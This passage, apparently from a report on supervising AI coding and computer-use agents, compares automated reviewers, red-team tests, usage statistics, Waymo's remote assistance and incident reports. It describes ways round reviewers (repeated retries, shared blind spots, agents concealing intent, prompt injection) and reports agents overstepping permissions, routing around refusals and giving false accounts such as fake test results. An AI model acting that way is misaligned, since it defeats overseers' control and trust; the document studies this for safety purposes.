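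*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing grades of delegation. In the study, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed.

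This is some evidence for having users approve plans, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands (39% against 3%). But a plan may prevent problems by making the task clearer to the agent, without helping the user notice when the agent departs from the plan. A company that relies on plan approval would still need another way to catch errors during the work.

The supervisory veto has the least direct evidence. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but didn't test one. An experiment could randomly assign people to the four grades and give them all the same agent with the same planted errors. It would need to measure residual loss, wrong refusals and working time as well as the catch rate. Full delegation would score zero on catch rate even if the company could easily reverse every mistake the next morning.

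## Tests of automated reviewers and monitors

An automated reviewer can stop only the actions that reach it. Claude Code and Codex let most actions run without review, so their reviewers' catch rates apply to only a small part of what an agent does.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic calls Claude Code's automated review "auto mode". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies decides what happens:

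1. Claude Code checks the action against permission rules that the user or organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule sends it to a person, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit most files in its working folder.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, a separate AI model. This includes most commands to the operating system and most network requests.
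4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets a refusal and looks for another way to do the job.

Some users have an "allow" rule for any command that starts a Python program, and such a program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.

The reviewer follows rules written in ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, hard-deny rules come first, and neither an exception nor a request from the user can override them. The built-in hard-deny rule covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Soft-deny rules cover destructive actions, which the reviewer may allow if the user asked for exactly that action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

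The reviewer may never approve a hard-denied action, but it must first recognise the action as one. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule at step 1, where ordinary software blocks them before the model is involved. A company can also accidentally remove the built-in rule against leaking data if it writes its own hard-deny list without the keyword that keeps the defaults.

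A block often leads to a safer route. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. These limits matter because a reviewer can block an action once and allow it the next time. If a reviewer blocks a harmful command 89% of the time and each decision is independent, an agent that proposes the command up to three times has about a 30% chance of getting it through.

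Unattended runs usually have nobody available to step in. The first version of auto mode ended such a run when the run reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue, so a company that wants someone to investigate repeated blocks has to set up its own alert.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Auto-review handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary, along with some actions in connected apps. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Of those seven cases, the agent found a safer alternative in four and asked the user in three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

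| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, most edits in the working folder, and actions that the user's rules allow | Anything that the sandbox and approval policy already allow |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, project instructions and most of the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results |
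| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | A person decides | Codex stops the agent's current turn |

OpenAI instructs the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround after a denial. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but Auto-review checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

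Unlike auto mode, Auto-review is off by default. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions") covers the latest version, now labelled "Approve for me", which users have to enable in the settings and then select. OpenAI recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks.

The two companies also disagree about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and hides tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an injection. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. Codex's reviewer can check because it sees the results, but this also exposes it to any hostile text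 in them.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. With the agent's messages and tool results added, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, meaning things an agent did in pursuit of the user's goal that the user wouldn't have approved. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

### The developers' own tests

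In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The reviewer worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and was instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasoned at length, but only about actions the first had flagged.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
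|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoided about 810 wrong blocks per 10,000 actions, but it missed more harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, the additional misses cost about $5,200 per 10,000 actions. The second stage is then worthwhile only if each wrong block costs more than about $6.40. With only the first stage, at a wrong-block rate of 8.5%, wrong blocks alone would use up the limit of 20 in about 235 actions, and the user would be back to approving by hand. This is a reason to keep the second stage, even though a wrong block usually causes just one retry by the agent, which seems to favour using only the first.

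The 17% corresponds to about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test set also contained only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully.

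Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review in April 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when others, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, are included, though the researchers often judged that the cases Auto-review allowed weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff.

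Each company wrote or selected its own test cases, so these results don't show which reviewer is better. But both reviewers caught a smaller share of overeager actions than of deliberate attacks (83% versus 94% for Anthropic's, and 90% versus 99% for OpenAI's). This makes sense because an overeager action serves the user's goal and looks like ordinary problem-solving, while an attack often sends data somewhere the user never mentioned.

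In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a third reviewer, which has the same name as OpenAI's but is part of the coding tool Cursor. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly to find unstable verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks for the same action. Unstable verdicts usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were too vague. In use, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, but these figures don't measure how much harm it catches, only how much it disturbs users.

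### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that the British AI safety company ran with Anthropic. Neither company states who paid for it. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic failures, including data leaks and safety-related threats, into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the reviewer, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

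The result on unseen attacks is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have fixed the others one by one. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks. If it started at 12%, the reported changes would have brought it down to about 8%. Neither company names the version of the reviewer, gives the number of attacks, or reports whether the improved reviewer blocked more safe actions. This last omission is important because any reviewer can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions. Anthropic adds that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

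Anthropic commissioned the second outside test from Trajectory Labs, which compared Claude Code 2.1.205 with Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17, 2026. The testers used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

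| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

This result is better evidence for the Claude models than for auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to block. Auto-review had many more attacks to block, and successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720 when it was on. The test therefore provides more evidence that Codex's reviewer helps, even though Codex did worse overall.

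Ten runs of one scenario provide much less evidence than ten different scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but attacks could still plausibly succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who can adjust to the current model may do better. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports a later outside test in which attacks on auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in samples of five runs each.

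The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a high setting. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may not apply to that version.

### Shared blind spots

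A good catch rate in tests can be misleading if the reviewer tends to miss the mistakes the agent tends to make. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions to a reviewer that caught 90% of harmful actions in tests. If their errors are independent, ten get through. If 40 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 46 get through.

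The agent and the reviewer are often closely related models. A user who chooses Sonnet 5 as the agent normally gets Sonnet 5 as the reviewer too, and Codex's reviewer is also a Codex agent. Gomes and McPeak tried a wide range of models as reviewers, but chose one for its balance of speed and judgement. None of the three developers' accounts compares a reviewer from the agent's model family with one from a different family.

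Planted failures can't settle whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, because the agent didn't make those mistakes. The 52 overeager actions are better evidence, since Claude made them and another Claude model reviewed them. The reviewer missed them three times as often as it missed synthetic data leaks. Shared blind spots would produce this gap, but overeager actions may simply be harder to judge. Giving the same 52 actions to an equally capable reviewer from another developer would help separate these explanations.

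Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if both models lack the same information. In the customer clean-up, a reviewer from any developer could reasonably approve the deletions, because nothing in the request or the command mentions the reseller. Access to the reseller's accounts would help more than a second model. Cursor's reviewer has a small advantage of this kind because it can open files before it decides. For example, it can read a script when the command to run it doesn't show what the script does.

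Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to catch an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because the agent could make requests that look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where there is no review. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic likewise treats action review and reasoning monitoring as complementary. Reading the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an ordinary action, and reviewing actions alone can still catch a harmful one when the agent conceals its reasons.

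### Blocking, alerting and logging

The same model can block an action before it runs, alert a person in time to stop it, or help audit the log later. These jobs have different deadlines, so a monitor that does one well may not do the others well.

| Job | Grade that depends on it | How much delay it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Per-action approval, and batched approval when the batch takes effect | As long as the action can wait |
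| Alerting | Supervisory veto | The time until the harm, minus the time a person needs to respond |
| Logging | Full delegation | Until the company can no longer repair the damage |

A slow blocking review does no direct harm, because the action waits for it, but the delays add up. At three seconds per review, the 2,400 deletions and emails in the customer clean-up would wait two hours in total. Gomes and McPeak therefore wanted a small, fast model. They found that models with less reasoning weren't always faster, because some had difficulty interpreting the policy and took longer to reach a worse answer.

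Reviews also use computing time. A customer complains in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the reviewer took far more turns than the models the company had chosen. OpenAI advises customers with many routine requests to add narrow permissions for the agent to act without asking, rather than teach the reviewer to approve those requests.

Apollo Research asks when a reviewer should block an action. An agent might change a settings file so that a program will reveal a password the next time it runs. A reviewer that blocks the change as soon as the agent writes it will also stop many drafts that would never have done harm, but one that waits for the program to run has only one chance to catch the problem. Claude Code's reviewer checks for such changes when the agent commits them to the project's history or uploads them, even if nothing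 runs then.

**Alerting.** Suppose the agent handles one customer every ten seconds, the monitor takes five minutes to recognise a pattern, and the supervisor takes another ten minutes to respond. By then the agent has handled 90 customers. The same monitor would be fast enough if the agent had announced the deletions a day in advance.

When there is time, a monitor can examine a whole run and find harm that no single action reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored access to a limited group.

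A test that scores whole runs can overstate how well a reviewer blocks harm. On one set of difficult cases, Trębacz and colleagues counted Auto-review as successful if it would have rejected any action in the run, and it succeeded 96.1% of the time. This measure is reasonable for an audit but may be too generous for blocking, because the first rejection could come after the harmful action.

False alarms also matter more when they go to a person than to an agent. If a monitor had the error rates from Anthropic's first tests and one action in 1,000 were harmful, it would raise about 40 false alarms and eight correct ones in 10,000 actions. An agent can respond to a wrong block by trying something else, but a supervisor who finds that five of every six alerts are false may stop reading them, which is a form of approval fatigue.

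A monitor can't raise an alert about a run it doesn't cover. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in one lab's monitoring of its internal agents, and the lab then widened the coverage.

An audit of the agent's log can take days, as long as the company can still repair any damage it discovers. A company that keeps backups for 30 days but audits once a quarter will discover many wrong deletions too late to restore the records. The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to change it. By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks the agent's attempts to write to its own session records.

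An audit that covers only blocked actions can't find the reviewer's misses, which are among the approved actions. Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review's sessions by default, so a company can check a sample of them. OpenAI's illustration had 713 approvals, and an employee spending ten seconds on each could read them all in about two hours.

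## How people supervise agents and driverless cars in use

Outside experiments, people choose how closely to supervise an agent. Records of use show how much supervision they choose, but rarely whether it was the right amount. Some of the most detailed records come from Claude Code. Driverless taxis offer a comparison, since machines have operated unattended for longer in that field.

### From approving to interrupting

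In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

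Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this explanation is right, experienced users have moved from per-action approval to a supervisory veto.

This is plausible, but Anthropic reports the two trends separately and doesn't give the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions. The additional interruptions could come from experienced users who still approve actions by hand, while those who auto-approve have stopped watching, which would mean they have delegated fully rather than kept a veto.

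The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to auto-approve in their first week. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time started every new user on manual approval.

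Many interruptions weren't vetoes at all. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

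If the 32% applies to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The study can't show whether those were the right turns to intervene in, or how many other turns someone should have stopped.

A higher interruption rate isn't necessarily better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because people stop paying attention, so a company needs to track the mistakes as well.

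The length of a turn affects how useful a veto can be. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user may watch simply because they are waiting. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

People also appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

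An agent can also help people supervise it by stopping to ask questions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

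Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Many people drop manual approval when they can, which supports the claim about friction. But the study didn't measure how much harm followed under each kind of supervision, so it doesn't settle whether approving every action makes people safer.

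### Approvals and bypasses in mid-2026

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. They rejected 39% of plans. A plan is easier to judge because it is in ordinary language, and easier to reject because the agent hasn't done the work yet. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% rejection rate shows that they think about plans, not that they catch dangerous ones.

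The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users' settings are more informative because they show how many prompts people have removed altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends broad rules of this kind. The share of users with their own rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

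In addition, 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

A company whose policy requires per-action approval should therefore check its developers' settings. If a rule allows Python programs to run without approval, Claude Code may still prompt the developer before deleting a file directly, but not before running a Python program that deletes the same file. The developer keeps seeing prompts and may believe they are supervising everything important.

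### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm of at least level 7 (such as deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had a higher rate of such unrequested harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

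These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode leads to less harm overall. If people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, the percentages would imply about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Auto mode is safer overall only if the systems flag its sessions less than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. The systems might flag auto mode more often if they react to attempts that the reviewer then blocks. Counting those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without reducing harm.

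Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw, because many users have broad rules that let commands run without approval. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handled those cases.

Another problem is that the grader is a model, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its grades matched a person's judgement. If the grader shares a blind spot with the automated reviewer, it will tend to score the reviewer's misses as harmless, which also favours auto mode.

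The comparison fits with the planted-command experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than manual approval as many people practise it. They are much weaker evidence that auto mode is safer than approval by someone who reads each request.

For people who would otherwise turn the checks off, auto mode should be compared with having no reviewer at all. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks in response to prompts. Since mid-May, about 10% of its sessions have included at least one block.

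### The change of default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode instead of manual approval, unless the user had set another default. Enterprise customers and users of Claude through cloud providers or Anthropic's API still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

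New users therefore no longer start by approving actions by hand, as the February users did. Someone who does this for 50 sessions has a chance to learn what the agent normally does before they stop. Nobody has yet shown whether people who skip this stage are worse at recognising when to interrupt.

The October change also extends beyond programming. Anthropic noted in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so evidence from Claude Code is a weaker guide to how well people will supervise agents in those fields.

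### What practitioners report

Usage records show what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could report several ways of supervising agents:

| Way of supervising | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
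| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people use more than one grade of delegation. Their choice depends on the job. In the survey, 70.1% pay closer attention when work is important or risky, and 31.8% step back once an agent has performed reliably. Deadlines also affect how closely people check. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code and only tested that it worked.

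People seem to overestimate how much attention they pay to permission requests. When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Their scrutiny does at least follow the risk. Most (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost everyone is more comfortable granting read-only access. Some permissions they would never grant:

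- access to sensitive data (61.7%);
- access to email or other personal information (58.9%);
- full administrative control of the computer (56.1%);
- deletion (23.4%).

These refusals may not always hold in practice. A developer who would never let an agent open a file of passwords may have a rule that lets it run any Python program, including one that opens the file. The survey and Anthropic's settings data cover different people, so nobody knows how many developers both refuse this access and have such a rule. A company can avoid the problem by storing such files where the agent can't reach them.

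The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A user may click "allow" forty times because they are tired or in a hurry, and a system that predicts future decisions from past ones would treat those clicks as standing permission.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but carried on with the job, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. A user who refuses a command may mean "don't do it this way" or "don't do this at all". An agent that looks for another route is helpful in the first case but disobedient in the second, so the researchers suggest letting users refuse either one action or a whole approach. They also propose that agents say whether and how an action can be undone when they ask permission.

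An agent can cause trouble even when it stays within its permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Giving it access to only that project would have been safer.

All of this is self-reported by volunteers, some of them from the researchers' contacts. More than half worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers elsewhere, but the same people gave the mismatched reports of attention and reading.

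### A team that still requires approval

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach. Its web service lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on machines shared by many projects. The service has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it acts but needs confirmation for certain actions. At "autopilot", it never needs confirmation. The default is "approve", and the team has not moved any class of action to "autopilot".

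The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

The team doesn't yet have evidence that agents can reliably resubmit a repaired computation without human correction, so it doesn't let them do so unattended. One success came from a project to reconstruct the first images of a black hole. After two failed runs, an agent found that three of the four software packages it needed were missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt them and resubmitted the work, and all 55 jobs finished. But the researchers chose this case themselves, so it can't show how often a resubmission would go wrong.

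To collect better evidence, the service records, for each failed run, whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they ran the computation again, and how the rerun ended. It then prompts the user to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The team had no answers to analyse when it published, and most users so far have been the service's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

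These records will show whether repairs work, but not how often a user refuses a submission that would have gone wrong. The team would need to know that too, because the approval is meant to prevent such submissions. It could log every refusal and check a sample to see which were right.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff don't continuously monitor its cars. When a car's driving software is uncertain, it sends a specific question to a person, and it can use or reject the answer. This is full delegation within an operating boundary, except that the car can request help. The person who answers never takes over the driving.

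Waymo's remote staff have very little direct control over its cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress in a letter that it has never used remote driving. Waymo also said that some US staff could, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that nobody had done this outside training.

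In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The operators in the earlier aircraft experiments could manage between three and 15 aircraft, depending on what they had to do for each. Waymo's ratio is possible because its staff step in only when a car sends a request for help.

Waymo's cars can't be getting much help from remote staff. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff have 705,600 minutes a week to cover over 400,000 rides, which is less than 1.8 minutes per ride on average, even if they are never idle. The actual average is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on the industry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether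 the cars are becoming more independent or how many would be stranded if the staff were unavailable.

Being able to reject advice hasn't always protected Waymo's cars from bad advice. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that a person can introduce errors as well as catch them. A software agent has the same problem if it asks its user whether a customer is inactive and the user guesses.

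A larger weakness, which Claude's clarification questions share, is that staff hear only from cars that recognise a difficulty.

### Withdrawing the freeways

Waymo's record in 2026 also shows how a company or regulator can withdraw full delegation in one domain and keep it in another.

| 2026 | Freeways | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses driverless service in several cities | Service continues |
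| Late July | Driverless service begins to return | Service continues |
| November | California bars driverless service, and Waymo pauses it everywhere | Service continues |

The May pause followed several cases of cars driving into freeway sections closed for construction. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company stopped freeway service while it updated its software. A federal recall of 3,871 vehicles followed in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, gives two possible causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Either fault could occur without triggering a request for help.

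Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The problem returned on November 5, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

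On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that incidents in construction zones had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which California's order did not cover.

Waymo still tests on freeways, but with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it has in effect gone back from full delegation to a supervisory veto on those roads. It can keep collecting evidence there without relying on the software alone. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the state wants enough evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway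 situations. Potter adds that the state has set no timeline.

Waymo says that neither of the November incidents the state cited caused a collision or an injury, and it estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The restriction can be reasonable even if both claims are true, because an average over all driving can hide a serious problem on one type of road, and a regulator should act before a construction worker is hurt. A company supervising software agents should likewise count near misses, separately for each kind of action.

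The state could have barred the cars only from construction zones, which would have restricted Waymo much less, but the cars couldn't have followed that rule reliably because failing to recognise those zones was part of the problem. They can, however, tell from a map whether a road is a freeway. An operating boundary has to depend on something that the system, or a separate control around it, can detect. In the customer clean-up, telling the agent not to delete the records of customers who buy through the reseller would fail because the database doesn't identify them. The company could instead remove the agent's ability to delete records and let it continue drafting emails.

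## Incident reports and tests of rollback

An agent will sometimes do damage even with a reviewer and an operating boundary. The lasting loss depends on how soon somebody notices the damage and how much of it they can reverse.

### How coding agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. (In "YOLO mode", an agent acts without asking.) Users filed 205 of the reports as GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The 290 reports exclude duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They consist of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled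 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

Many reports have more than one cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The software around the model didn't prevent the harm | 218 |
| The model made a mistake, ignored an instruction or obeyed an attacker | 168 |
| User review failed | 105 |

Some of the model's small mistakes had large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 28 reports, the software dropped the user's instruction from the agent's working memory when it compressed a long session. Apart from rigid policies, the most common failure of the surrounding software, found in 77 reports, was that rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the commands it could run instead.

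Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 came from users who had let the agent's actions run without a prompt, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the action would do. Six reports fall into both groups. The first group's products offered per-action approval, but their agents were working under full delegation. Clearer prompts might have helped the second group, but not the first, who saw none. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

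These counts can't show how often agents do damage, because people don't report uneventful sessions. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, which may only mean that Claude Code had more users.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded how recovery went in the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack. Where this was clear from the report, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. The earlier cost example assumed that backups would restore nine in ten harmful changes. People who get a file back in seconds probably don't often report it, so the true share of easy repairs is likely higher than 31%, but a company shouldn't assume nine in ten until it has tested restoring from its own backups.

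Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. That figure is probably too high, since unnoticed losses are rarely reported on GitHub. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps, in 11%.

### Two deleted databases

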